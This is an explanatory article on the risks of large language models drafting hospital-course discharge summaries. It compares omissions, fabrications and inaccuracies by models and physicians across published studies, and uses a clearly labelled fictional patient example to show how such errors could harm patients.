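# Summarising a hospital stay with language models: the risks of omitted and invented clinical facts

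## The hospital course and its faults before language models

A discharge summary is the document a hospital sends on when a patient leaves. It lists diagnoses, medicines, test results and follow-up appointments. It also includes the hospital course, a narrative of why the patient came in, what the doctors found and did, and how the patient fared. Clinicians have traditionally written this narrative themselves. Large language models, programs that generate text after training on very large amounts of it, can now draft it from the other notes of the stay for a clinician to edit. A draft may leave out a fact that the next doctor needs, or report an event that never occurred. Physicians' own summaries had serious faults long before language models, and a fair judgement of the drafts has to start from those faults.

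### The paper trail of a hospital stay

The record of a hospital stay begins with an admission note, which covers the patient's complaint, past illnesses, usual medicines, the examination on arrival and a first plan. Each day after that, the team writes a progress note on the patient's condition, new results and changes to the plan. Specialists add consultation notes, and the record also includes laboratory values, scan reports and accounts of procedures. About 80% of the electronic record is free text, according to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, a study from a network of five London hospitals, and clinicians search it by hand when they write the discharge summary.

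Who writes the hospital course varies. *Comprehensive Quality of Discharge Summaries at an Academic Medical Center* (Horwitz, Jenq and colleagues, 2013) examined summaries from Yale–New Haven Hospital, where the writer was usually a specialist nurse on the cardiology service, a second- or third-year trainee doctor on the teaching teams, and a hospitalist (a doctor who specialises in inpatient care) elsewhere. The hospital's guideline was to write the course "by problem", so a patient with pneumonia and failing kidneys would get a paragraph on each.

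One summary takes 15 to 30 minutes to write, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*. Doctors struggle to find that time. The University of California, San Francisco produces nearly 59,000 such narratives a year, and its doctors receive a page every 15 minutes on average, according to UCSF's *GPT-4-DCS* (2025), a proposal to pilot drafts by a language model. Some of them finish their summaries at home in the evening. Doctors also put work with firmer deadlines first. Leora Horwitz, who led the Yale study, explained in an interview, CardioExchange's *Low-Quality Discharge Summaries May Have Consequences* (2015), that a new patient needs a full admission work-up within 24 hours and a current patient needs a note every day, but few hospitals in her experience required the summary on the day of discharge. The American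 regulations that Horwitz and colleagues reviewed set no limit stricter than 30 days.

In *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, Subramanian and Rosner (2025) list the readers of discharge summaries as family doctors, clinicians in nursing facilities, consulting physicians and, increasingly, patients. Hospital doctors also read the last summary when a patient comes back. Many of these readers work outside the hospital's record system and may see nothing else about the stay. In *Optimizing Discharge Summaries*, a survey of primary care clinicians at eight American academic institutions, respondents ranked the hospital course among the most important sections but said they had little time to read it.

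### What studies of physicians' summaries found

A 2007 review by Kripalani and colleagues covered 55 observational studies of discharge communication, found by searching the medical literature up to November 2006. Its figures, as reported by Patient Care Online, are ranges because the studies differed considerably. Diagnostic test results were missing from 33% to 63% of summaries, discharge medicines from 2% to 40%, follow-up plans from 2% to 43%, and the treatment or hospital course from 7% to 22%. Tests still awaiting a result at discharge went unmentioned in 65%. The doctor had the summary at the first visit after discharge in only 12% to 34% of cases, and after four weeks in 51% to 77%. *Association of admission and patient characteristics with quality of discharge letters* cites the same review for the finding that about a quarter of summaries never reached the primary care physician.

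*Missing clinical information during primary care visits* (2005) describes a survey in Colorado in which 253 clinicians filled in a questionnaire after each visit, for 1,614 visits in all. They reported that important information was missing in 13.6% of the visits, most often laboratory results, then letters and dictated reports. In 44% of these cases they thought the gap was at least somewhat likely to harm the patient, and in just over half they believed the information existed outside their own clinical system. These figures are the clinicians' impressions and cover every kind of missing information, so it is unknown how much of it a good discharge summary would have supplied.

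In the Yale study, nurses trained in chart review read the discharge summaries of 377 patients aged 65 or over who had gone home after a heart attack, unstable angina, heart failure or pneumonia. Authors had dictated 46.3% of the summaries on the day of discharge and 24.7% more than a week later, and the hospital had not sent 38.3% to any outside physician. Every summary contained a hospital course, but far fewer included details the next doctor would act on. Only 12.2% noted whether any result was still pending, 8.0% described the patient's cognitive state, and 4.1% of those for heart failure gave the weight at discharge, which a family doctor can use to judge whether fluid is building up again. Horwitz and colleagues partly blamed the hospital's template, which included a prompt for the examination on admission but not for the one at discharge.

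Horwitz and colleagues' checklist gave credit for including a hospital course but, as they acknowledge, did not assess its accuracy. The medication lists in the same group of patients give some reason for concern, since more than a quarter contained a suspected error. Much of the older literature likewise measures missing categories of information fairly well but provides little evidence about false statements in the narrative. Counts of physicians' own errors, including invented facts, came mainly from later blinded comparisons between physicians and models.

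Recent audits show improvement in places. *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project* (Hudson, James and colleagues, 2026) reports the grades that clinicians at Salford Royal Hospital in England gave 1,876 summaries from 2017 to 2021, during a campaign to improve them. The clinicians rated the entry on medication changes "perfect" in 90.3% of summaries, the requests to the family doctor in 69.5% and the advice to patients in 59.7%. None of these fields is the hospital course. For *CareTransition-Audit*, Dasula, Desikan and colleagues (2026) had a clinician check 50 summaries against a list of 46 questions. The summaries came from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital, and on average contained 79.0% of the information on the checklist. This is one clinician's judgement of a small sample, and it again measures only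 whether information was present. Some summaries are also still late. In Exeter, Glover, Wright and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Timeliness of Discharge Summary Communication*, found that 22.6% of 57,367 summaries missed the hospital's target of two working days.

It is harder to establish how much these faults harm patients. Omissions could plausibly lead to missed follow-up. Horwitz and colleagues cite earlier work in which patients were significantly more likely to get a recommended test, referral or procedure after discharge if the summary mentioned it. Errors in medication lists could also do harm. A systematic review cited in *Medication information completeness in discharge summaries from a Norwegian rural hospital* found medication errors or unintended discrepancies in nearly half of adult and elderly patients after a hospital stay, though that figure includes errors from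 every cause. *REAMINAS*, a study of medication lists from an emergency department, found that mistakes in the admission list often remained in the discharge letter, from which a family doctor may copy them into a long-term prescription. A nursing-home doctor in *Following the (e-)Medication List From Pre-Admission to After Discharge at Norwegian Hospitals* had several times seen a hospital restart a drug that the home had stopped because it disagreed with the patient. When the patient was readmitted, the hospital had worked from the list of the first stay.

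The evidence conflicts on whether better discharge summaries are linked to fewer readmissions. Horwitz's group collected more than 1,500 summaries of heart failure patients from 46 hospitals and found a lower risk of readmission within 30 days when the summary contained more key elements and had gone to an outside clinician. Horwitz told CardioExchange that the summary might only be a marker of better care, since a hospital that sends good summaries may also check medicines carefully and telephone patients afterwards. Enrique Guadiana, a physician who commented on the interview, added that so few summaries recorded the patient's condition at discharge that differences in how ill the patients were could explain the result. A case-control study by Hansen, Strater and Smith, *Hospital discharge documentation and risk of rehospitalisation* (2011), found no lower risk with better summaries. *The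 impact of discharge letter content on unplanned hospital readmissions* (Adelsjö, Lehnbom and colleagues, 2024) scored the letters of 136 patients in Stockholm for eleven key elements and found that neither the total nor any single element correlated with readmission.

A sample of 136 could easily miss a modest effect. Readmission is also a crude measure, because it has so many other causes. *Evaluating insulin information provided on discharge summaries in a secondary care hospital* describes two patients who had errors about insulin in their summaries and were readmitted with diabetic problems, but the investigators could not attribute either readmission to the summary. The case for caring about discharge summaries therefore rests more on the mechanism by which errors could cause harm, and on individual cases, than on any measured effect on readmission. Reviewers have since tried to grade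 directly which errors can do harm, and how much.

### Why the task is hard for any author

The author of the hospital course has often not witnessed most of it. At UCSF, the discharging physician is on average the last of three who looked after the patient in turn, and must reconstruct the first days from the others' notes. The summary may also have several authors. Clinical experts who advised Dasula and colleagues described text that accumulates as patients move from intensive care to the ward and trainees rotate. They said one section can have too much detail while another lacks something critical.

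Copied-forward text is a further problem in electronic records. A doctor can start today's progress note from a copy of yesterday's and change only what is new. This saves typing, and doctors who commented on the UCSF proposal mentioned another motive, which is that a note carrying every event forward makes the discharge summary easier to write. The proposal's team replied that some colleagues simply turn the last progress note into the summary. These remarks come from one institution and do not measure how common the habit is. Suppose a note on the second day reads "continue heparin", the team stops the drug on the fourth, and nobody deletes the line. Several later notes then list heparin as a current treatment, and perhaps one sentence records that it was stopped. An author who trusts the most recent note, or the most frequent statement, will wrongly report that the treatment continued.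 Copying also lengthens the record, so the day's one new sentence sits among paragraphs the reader has already seen.

Other facts are in no earlier note. On the last day someone decides which of the old medicines the patient should resume, who will look up the outstanding biopsy result and what should prompt a return to hospital. The team may settle all this in conversation and first write it down in the discharge summary, or may not; the experts who advised Dasula and colleagues said that much of the summary's content is added near discharge. A doctor who was present can supply these facts from memory if they write the summary soon enough. *A systematic literature review and narrative synthesis on the risks* of discharge letters warns that an author who writes weeks afterwards no longer has current information and may lose important facts. A locum doctor or a computer program with only the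 notes to work from must leave a gap, ask, or guess.

Including everything can make a summary harder to use. British family doctors in *How can communication to GPs at hospital discharge be improved?* complained that the parts they needed were buried in "noise". The writer therefore has to judge salience, which is how much a fact deserves a place in the summary. There is no firm rule for this. Horwitz and colleagues noted that the guidelines rest on expert opinion, and that no validated evidence showed which contents improve patients' outcomes.

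### Omission, fabrication, inaccuracy and faithfulness

All four terms compare a summary with its source notes, meaning the admission, progress, consultation and other notes from which the author works.

An *omission* is a clinically important fact that is in the source notes but missing from the summary. Failing to mention that the team stopped a patient's blood thinner after a stomach bleed is an omission, but leaving out a normal potassium level is not. Reviewers have to judge which facts are important, so even careful reviewers can count different numbers of omissions.

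A *fabrication* is a statement with no basis in the source notes, such as a claim that the patient had a colonoscopy when none of the notes mentions one. Many papers call this a "hallucination" or "confabulation".

An *inaccuracy* is a statement that has a basis in the notes but misreports them. For example, a summary might give the right drug at the wrong dose, name the left leg instead of the right, or say that a bleed happened before the patient was given a blood thinner when it happened after.

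*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the source notes support what a summary states. Fabrications and inaccuracies reduce it but omissions do not, so a perfectly faithful summary can still be dangerous. Faithfulness is also not quite the same as truth. A summary that repeats the outdated line about heparin is supported by a note but wrong about the patient, and a doctor may correctly remember a bedside conversation that the notes don't mention.

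### How a language model writes a summary

The model receives the source notes as one long text, together with an instruction, for example to write a brief hospital course by problem. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The software picks one, usually among the most probable, adds it to the text and runs the computation again, until the model produces a token that marks the end. In symbols, if x is the notes and the instruction, and y₁, y₂, … y_T are the tokens of the summary, then

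P(y₁ … y_T | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁).

The probabilities come from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous amount of text. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions.

Since x appears in every factor, the notes influence each word, and much of a draft can come straight from them. But patterns in all the other text the model has learned from also influence each word. Accounts of pneumonia very often go on to describe a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics and a discharge in stable condition, so those phrases are probable continuations even for a patient who went home still on a drip. The basic procedure doesn't check whether the notes support the finished sentence. It also doesn't list the important facts and check that the draft includes them,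 so a single line from the third day, somewhere in a hundred pages, may have too little influence on the probabilities to appear in the draft. Developers can add such checks around the model.

The same procedure produces fluent prose. Grammar and stock clinical phrases recur in millions of documents, so a model learns them far more easily than the details of one patient, who appears in none of them. A colleague's confident, well-ordered account gives a reader some reason to think the colleague has read the chart, but a model's does not, because a model writes as smoothly about invented details as about real ones. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), UCSF physicians who did not know which narratives came from a model found the model's more coherent and concise than their colleagues', but also found more errors in them.

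## Which omissions and inventions can harm a patient

Mr A is a fictional 71-year-old patient who spends six days in hospital with pneumonia. These five excerpts are also invented, and a real set of source notes would be much longer.

- *Admission note, day 1.* Fever and cough for three days. Takes ramipril for blood pressure, naproxen for painful knees, levothyroxine 125 micrograms for an underactive thyroid. Chest X-ray: pneumonia right lower lobe, small PE. Start co-amoxiclav.
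- *Progress note, day 2.* Itchy rash since last night. Stop co-amoxiclav, start doxycycline. Creatinine has doubled: acute kidney injury. Stop naproxen, hold ramipril.
- *Night doctor, day 3.* Pulse 140, new atrial fibrillation. Normal rhythm again after three hours. Family doctor to check for recurrence.
- *Infection consultation, day 4.* Brother had tuberculosis last year. Have sent sputum for TB culture, result in up to eight weeks.
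- *Progress note, day 5.* No fever, off oxygen, creatinine falling. Home tomorrow. Do not restart ramipril until family doctor has rechecked kidneys.

Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Co-amoxiclav is a penicillin. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that allows clots to form in the heart, which can lead to a stroke. A language model could plausibly turn such notes into the following draft, which is also invented.

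> Mr A came in with fever and cough. A chest X-ray showed pneumonia of the right lower lobe and a small pulmonary embolism. He began treatment with co-amoxiclav, changed to doxycycline on day 2 and then developed an itchy rash. The team stopped naproxen and withheld ramipril. His condition improved steadily and he went home on day 6. He should restart ramipril, continue levothyroxine 125 micrograms daily and attend the respiratory clinic in six weeks.

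The draft reads well and contains eight errors.

| Error | What really happened | What the next clinician might do |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted pending result | The laboratory was still waiting for the TB culture to grow | Never look for the result, so that treatment starts late if it is positive |
| Omitted reason for stopping a medicine | Naproxen stopped because of the kidney injury | Prescribe it again when his knees hurt |
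| Omitted complication | Three hours of atrial fibrillation | Not check his pulse, or consider a blood thinner to prevent a stroke |
| Lost negation | "Do not restart ramipril" before a kidney test | Restart it at once and risk further kidney damage |
| Wrong order of events | The rash came first, during treatment with co-amoxiclav | Record an allergy to doxycycline and give him a penicillin again |
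| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | "PE" meant pleural effusion, fluid around the lung | Treat a clot that never existed with months of blood thinners |
| Invented follow-up plan | None of the notes mentions a clinic | Leave the follow-up X-ray to a clinic that isn't expecting him |
| Error already in the notes | His family doctor had just cut levothyroxine to 75 micrograms, and the admitting doctor copied an old list | Put the dose back up |

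The draft omits the culture, the kidney injury and the atrial fibrillation. It misstates the ramipril, the rash and the effusion, which the notes record correctly. The clinic appointment is a fabrication. The levothyroxine dose is wrong but matches the notes. Errors can also make each other worse. Too much levothyroxine over several months can bring on atrial fibrillation, and the doctor who raises Mr A's dose will not know that he has just had an episode.

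Real documents contain similar errors, some of them made by physicians. *Quality of discharge summaries prepared by first year internal medicine residents* reports that new doctors at three Canadian hospitals gave no reason for a medication change in 13 of 82 summaries. *Structure, content, unsafe abbreviations, and completeness of discharge summaries* reports 750 unexplained abbreviations in 100 Austrian summaries, each of which a reader has to work out from context. Timelines can also be wrong, as in *Human medical documentation significantly outperforms ChatGPT‐4o in critical clinical dimensions*, a test on children's orthopaedic cases. There, 14 of 60 evaluations of the model's summaries found inconsistencies such as conflicting dates for the first symptoms. A single wrong word can mislead. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, one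 physician who tried a chart-summary tool found "severe" where the record had "moderate" for a narrowed heart valve.

Models can omit facts even when they have room to include them. Das, Ahmed and Sakib (2025), in *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts*, had several models rewrite a discharge report for the patient in at most 1,000 characters. The report called for repeat liver tests. Gemma 2 and Llama left these out of the follow-up plan, although their summaries were only 505 and 617 characters long. Qwen2.5 gave the patient's age as 45, which appears nowhere in the anonymised report.

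A model can also invent an examination. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial AI scribes, which write notes from recorded consultations. During one telephone call, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient at that point but could not. The resulting note included a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. Anyone reading it later would assume that a doctor had looked at the skin.

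### Errors that begin in the notes

Checking Mr A's draft against his notes would not catch the mistake in his levothyroxine dose. The mistake would not show during his stay either, because the drug acts slowly and a few days at the old dose would have no visible effect.

Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, measured how many errors copied text brings into the notes of an intensive care unit in Oregon. A reviewer compared the copied passages in 173 progress notes by trainee doctors with the medication record, scan reports and signed orders. The reviewer found 521 errors, and 86% of the notes had at least one. Of these errors, 61% were omissions, such as a plan that left out an antibiotic the patient was receiving. Another 28% contradicted the record. One note repeated "no new imaging" from two days earlier, although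 the patient had had two X-rays in the past day. The remaining 11% were out of date. One note described the team stopping dobutamine, a drug that supports the heart, because the patient had improved, but the patient had since got worse and was back on the drug. Since a single reviewer judged notes from one unit, the exact rate may not hold elsewhere, but a model that summarises such notes will have many false statements in its input.

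Other facts never reach the notes. *Lost in transcription*, a study of surgical ward rounds, reports that nearly a third of the "major" discussion, meaning talk with a direct or serious bearing on care, was missing from patients' notes. The notes for 11% of patients contained at least one wrong plan.

*Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024), a thesis on automating this task, warns against treating source notes as the truth. It proposes a separate step before summarising, in which a model looks for contradictions in the notes and a clinician resolves them. It also cautions that the time on a note may not be when the events in it happened, because doctors copy old text and write down what patients recall. The proposed step would help with the stale lines that Grattan and colleagues describe if another part of the record contradicts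 them. It would not help Mr A, because his notes give only one dose of levothyroxine, so there is no contradiction to find. Someone would have to check the dose with him or his family doctor.

### Why an omission is harder to notice

A family doctor who reads that Mr A had a pulmonary embolism diagnosed by plain X-ray can doubt it, because doctors normally look for such a clot with a CT scan. A call to the ward would settle the matter. The doctor can also ask Mr A when the rash appeared. But nothing in the draft would prompt the doctor to ask about the missing TB culture. The doctor also can't tell from the sentence about steady improvement that Mr A had atrial fibrillation one night.

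A template can make some gaps visible, though no template has a heading for everything that might go wrong during a stay. A reader who finds an empty line headed "results pending" may ask why it is empty. If a summary doesn't mention pending results at all, as most in the Yale study didn't, the reader can't tell whether there were none or the author forgot them.

Readers check only what seems doubtful, and an invented clinic appointment six weeks after pneumonia seems ordinary. Even for a reader who can open the source notes, a fabrication takes longer to refute than an inaccuracy. One line in the notes shows that the draft is wrong about ramipril, but the reader has to search all the notes to establish that none mentions the clinic appointment. *CuraView* (2026) makes the same distinction in describing a system for detecting such errors. The system can compare a wrong test result with the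 record, but it can only flag an invented operation as suspicious because the record contains no evidence for it.

### Which facts are important enough

For most patients, the summary can omit a normal potassium level. But Mr A has just had a kidney injury, and his family doctor will soon decide about ramipril, which can raise potassium, so his summary should include the result. Importance also depends on the reader. The family doctor needs to know who will look up the TB culture, while a cardiologist who sees Mr A next year will care more about the heart tracing from day 3. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* notes that hospital doctors and family doctors disagree about how comprehensive the narrative should be.

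As one would expect, reviewers agree less about omissions than about false statements. In *Summarization of Narrative Clinical Data of Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, raters scored summaries written by people and by models. Their agreement was 0.69 for accuracy and 0.41 for thoroughness, on a measure where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had pairs of trainee emergency doctors compare model summaries with the original notes. Before discussion, the paired reviewers agreed on 95.8% of judgements about inaccuracies, 93.6% about fabrications and 91.9% about omissions. These figures differ little, and all probably overstate how well reviewers agree about errors, since most sections of a summary have none and reviewers easily agree about those. Reviewers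 could also count an omission they considered minor. One listed a missing drug test that was positive for cocaine but called it "not extremely relevant".

The instructions given to reviewers can affect the count even more. Fox and colleagues had an AI model review 1,295 suspected errors of all kinds twice, using the same notes. It upheld 9.3% when told to reject any error it could defensibly refute, and 79.0% under a lenient instruction. Omissions made up 23.1% of all errors in their own audit and 54% to 86% in the earlier audits they compare it with, and they argue that differences in method could account for a spread of that size. An omission rate is hard to interpret without knowing the reviewers' threshold for counting an error.

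### Grading the potential for harm

Since a missing TB culture and a missing normal blood test would each count as one omission, researchers also grade how much harm an error could do. The scale that Williams and colleagues used comes from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), an American government body. AHRQ designed the original for harm that patients had suffered. The adapted version rates harm that could follow:

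- 0: none
- 1: distress or inconvenience, such as mild and passing anxiety or pain
- 2: a need for additional treatment
- 3: temporary harm
- 4: permanent harm, including a lasting susceptibility to disease
- 5: lifelong injury or disfigurement
- 6: severe permanent harm
- 7: death

Levels 4 and 5 overlap, since both cover lifelong injury. A larger problem is that the scale has no separate rating for the probability of harm. One reviewer of Mr A's draft could reasonably imagine a short delay before someone finds the culture result and score the omission 3, while another could just as reasonably imagine untreated tuberculosis and score it 7.

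Raters disagree even about harm that has already happened. *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* (2015) describes surveys in which hospital safety managers scored the harm in nine written scenarios. In three of the nine, fewer than 60% chose the same score. Agreement beyond chance was moderate, at 0.51 for one version of the scale and 0.47 for the next. AHRQ PSNet (2015), the agency's patient safety site, summarises another study in which nurses also agreed rather poorly. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* used AHRQ's categories to rate a model's answers to medical questions, but warned that the categories might not be valid for that purpose and that readers should treat the ratings as subjective estimates. The same caution applies to harm ratings for discharge summaries.

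### Where errors fell in 100 emergency summaries

Williams and colleagues randomly selected 100 visits to UCSF's emergency department between 2012 and 2023 by adults who then went home. OpenAI's GPT-4 condensed one doctor's note per visit from about 800 words to about 235. A third of the summaries had no errors. Inaccuracies appeared in 10%, fabrications in 42% and omissions in 47%.

Omissions were most common in the physical examination, where 20% of summaries left out something relevant, and in the history of the complaint, where 10% did. The omitted facts included a cut on the left side, a heart murmur and a concern about a paracetamol overdose. Most fabrications were in the plan or among other events of the visit. Eleven were details of outpatient follow-up that nobody had arranged, including appointments with rheumatology and neurology for one patient. This pattern fits the way models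 generate text, since plans contain many stock phrases, while a finding such as the cut is specific to one patient.

The study itself caused some of the fabrications, because the researchers used anonymised notes and in 15 cases the model filled in words that the anonymising software had removed. The model also added advice on when to return to hospital, which was often suitable for the patient but missing from the note. Without these errors and the invented follow-up instructions, 47% of the summaries would have been error-free instead of 33%. It seems fair to be lenient about standard advice to come back if a fever returns. An invented appointment is different, because the patient doesn't have one, even if it would be a good idea.

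One senior emergency doctor then scored each error for potential harm. The average was 0.57 out of 7, between no harm and inconvenience. Three errors scored 4 or more. One scored 6 because the model had completed an anonymised passage with a probable stroke when the patient had a migraine. The other two were omissions that each scored 4. One summary left out that staff had triggered the hospital's stroke alert, and another left out an eye pressure measurement.

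Serious errors like these barely change an average score. The errors in the detailed list add up to 122, so their scores total about 70 points, and the three serious errors account for 14 of them. Without those three, the average would fall only from 0.57 to about 0.47. An average can also make a dangerous model look safer than it is. Suppose one model makes 100 errors that each score 1, and another makes 95 that score 0 and five that score 7. The second model has the lower average, 0.35 compared with 1.0, although five of its errors could kill someone. A model could even improve its average by making extra harmless errors.

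The number of serious errors per 100 summaries is a better guide, but small studies measure it poorly. Three serious errors in 100 summaries is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 to nearly 9 per 100. Other studies also report serious errors alongside low averages. In the inpatient study at the same hospital, *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, whole narratives averaged below 1, yet six model errors and five physician errors scored 4 or more. *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery* reports an average correctness of 3.56 out of 5 from 15 surgeons, but 17 of their 150 ratings were the lowest possible. Fourteen of those 17 were for cases initially thought to have the wrong number of days since the operation. The review *Beyond accuracy and time saved* cites a pilot in which 5.3% of 356 AI-drafted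 notes had an error that could have caused serious or imminent harm if left uncorrected.

### Major and minor errors in consultation notes

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected, and minor otherwise. The researchers ran 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures, each using GPT-4 to write notes for 25 consultations, which produced 450 notes. Most of the consultations were mock primary care appointments with actors as patients. Fifty doctors took part in the review, with two checking each note sentence against the transcript and each transcript sentence against the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

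Of 12,999 note sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained what the researchers called hallucinations, and 84 of these (44%) were major. Only 43% of the hallucinations were pure inventions. Another 30% were negations, in which the note said something true was false, and the rest were unsupported causes or mixed-up topics. Asgari and colleagues considered the negations the most worrying because they appeared mostly in the plan and contradicted what the doctor had said. For major errors, they also estimated how likely the error was, which the 0 to 7 scale leaves out, and how bad the consequences could be, as makers of medical devices do.

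Of 49,590 transcript sentences, 1,712 (3.45%) contained relevant information that was missing from the note, and 286 of these omissions (16.7%) were major. The omission and invention rates have different denominators, so their ratio does not show how much more common omissions were.

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. That is true of a single error, but major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by 286 to 84. The true ratio may be lower, since one omitted fact can take up several sentences of conversation and so may be counted more than once. The overall rates also combine good and bad procedures. One experiment, in which the model first broke the transcript into separate facts, produced 25 of the 84 major hallucinations.

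All the authors were employees of Tortus AI, a company with a note-writing product, and they started from its prompts. They published their prompts, but an independent group would have had less to gain from a low error rate. Writing a note of one conversation is also much easier than writing a hospital course, which condenses several days of notes by different people. The percentages therefore cannot be used as error rates for discharge summaries.

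Studies disagree about whether a typical omission is less serious than a typical false statement. In *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization* (2023), clinicians marked 57% of incorrect statements as critical and 37% of missing ones, which agrees with the findings of Asgari and colleagues. But in the emergency summaries, omissions scored higher than fabrications (0.67 against 0.42), and in the inpatient study, five of the model's six most serious errors were omissions. Differences in counting probably explain part of the disagreement. The doctors who checked the transcripts sentence by sentence recorded many small omissions, which lowered the proportion that were major. In the emergency study, the fabrications included harmless standard advice, which lowered their score.

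The number of omissions matters as well as their severity, and newer models still make many. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compares ward-round records for poisoned patients written by physicians with those written by two recent models, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The models averaged 1.45 and 1.62 omissions per record, compared with 0.68 for the physicians, while fabrications were about equally rare in all three groups. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians at a Dutch hospital also rated model summaries less complete than physicians' but about as correct.

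## 2019 to 2023: early systems and the unsupported facts in their training data

The models in those comparisons write a hospital course when instructed to. Earlier models were much smaller and had to learn the task from examples. Developers gave them the source notes from thousands of past hospital stays and trained them to reproduce the hospital course a physician had written for each stay. Researchers also scored the models' output against these physician-written texts, which are called reference summaries.

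Early systems were either extractive, joining sentences selected from the notes without changing them, or abstractive, writing new text word by word as large language models do. Until about 2020, most systems that summarised whole hospital stays were extractive, partly because a copied sentence cannot contain a newly invented fact. Researchers mostly tried abstractive systems on shorter documents, such as single radiology reports.

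### How much physicians copy and how much they rewrite

Adams, Alsentzer and colleagues (2021), in *What's in a Summary?*, studied what hospital courses contain before anyone had built a system to write them on a large scale. Their dataset covered 109,726 admissions of 68,936 patients to Columbia University Irving Medical Center in New York between 2010 and 2014, with about two million admission, progress and consultation notes. The average stay had 19 notes totalling nearly 12,000 tokens, and its hospital course had about 260 tokens.

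Physicians mostly wrote the hospital course afresh after the opening, although 83% of the words in an average one also occurred in the notes. Of the matching stretches, 64% were single words and 25% were pairs, which any author writing about the same patient would be likely to use. The remaining 11% were very long and usually came at the start, where physicians paste in an opening line from an earlier note that gives the patient's age, history and complaint. Physicians organised the rest of the text by problem, whereas the notes are in date order.

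Extractive systems, which copy sentences from the notes, are limited in how closely they can match a reference summary. Adams and colleagues scored several by word overlap with the reference, on a scale from 0 to 1. Sentences picked at random scored 0.17 and a trained selector scored 0.27. Even a program that could look at the reference while choosing sentences reached only about 0.5. LexRank, a method that picks the sentences most similar to all the others, scored 0.18. It works well on news, where repetition is a sign of importance, but much of the repetition in hospital notes comes from copying and pasting. Nearly a quarter of the note sentences were exact duplicates of earlier ones.

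The important facts were also scattered. The most informative tenth of a patient's notes contained just over half of the medical terms that the physician used in the summary, and finding the rest meant reading nearly everything. An abstractive system could reorder and reword this material. But because a hospital course has about 26 different medical terms in a short text, Adams and colleagues warned that a model could easily confuse a drug the patient tolerated with one the team had stopped, or the patient's illness with a relative's. They recommended a hybrid that would copy long passages where physicians do and write new text elsewhere. Large language models need no special design for this, because the same model can copy or reword a phrase.

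### Selecting sentences first and rewriting them afterwards

Abstractive systems were also limited in how much text they could process at once. BART, a widely used model of the time, could process about 1,000 tokens, less than a tenth of the notes from an average stay at Columbia. In *Towards Clinical Encounter Summarization*, Shing, Shivade and colleagues (2021) therefore used an extractive program to pick out the relevant sentences and an abstractive one to rewrite them. A clinician who doubted the result could go back to the selected sentences, and from there to the notes. The researchers tested this on about 6,000 stays from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston database, and generated seven sections of the discharge summary, including the hospital course.

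To measure faithfulness, they used software to list the medical terms in the draft (D), in the notes (N) and in the reference (R), and then calculated three proportions:

- precision: the terms found in all three, divided by all terms in D
- recall: the terms found in all three, divided by the terms found in both N and R
- incorrect hallucination rate: the terms found only in D, divided by all terms in D

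This version of recall does not penalise a draft for lacking a fact that was never in the notes. For the hospital course, BART reached a recall of only 24% to 27% when it rewrote all the selected sentences together. A different model rewrote them one at a time and reached 53%, but its precision was lower, so its drafts contained more clutter.

Fabrications were most common in the family history, where BART often wrote "no family history". Physicians had usually written "non-contributory", and the heading was often blank in the notes, which is not evidence that the patient's relatives were healthy. In another case, a system changed a creatinine of 1.3 to 1.5. Every system missed the same patient's angina, which was in the physician's summary but not in the earlier notes, so no system working only from those notes could have reported it correctly.

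Current models can read all the notes from most hospital stays at once, so developers no longer need a selection step just to fit the notes within the model's input limit. Programs that check a finished draft still retrieve the relevant sentences from the notes first.

### Reference summaries that state more than the notes

The summaries used as training data often included facts with no apparent support in the patient's notes. In *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*, Adams, Shing and colleagues (2022) compared the hospital-course summaries in the MIMIC-III dataset with the notes from the same stays, for 47,553 patients. Only 60% of the diagnoses, drugs, procedures, treatments and tests in the summaries had a match in the notes. Of about a million summary sentences, 59% failed at least one of two automatic tests of whether the notes supported them.

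For each word yₜ of a physician's reference summary, the training algorithm computes a penalty, −log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is the patient's notes. The penalty is large if the model gave that word a low probability. One reference summary said that a coughing patient had received Robitussin, a cough syrup. The matching notes mentioned an occasional cough but no syrup, so the physician was using information the model did not have. The model could not learn from this example how to find the drug in the notes, but it could reduce its penalty by learning that summaries of coughing patients often mention Robitussin. If three in ten such summaries name it, the model minimises its average penalty by giving the name a probability of 0.3, even though nothing in the notes supports it. The model may then write that another patient with a cough received Robitussin.

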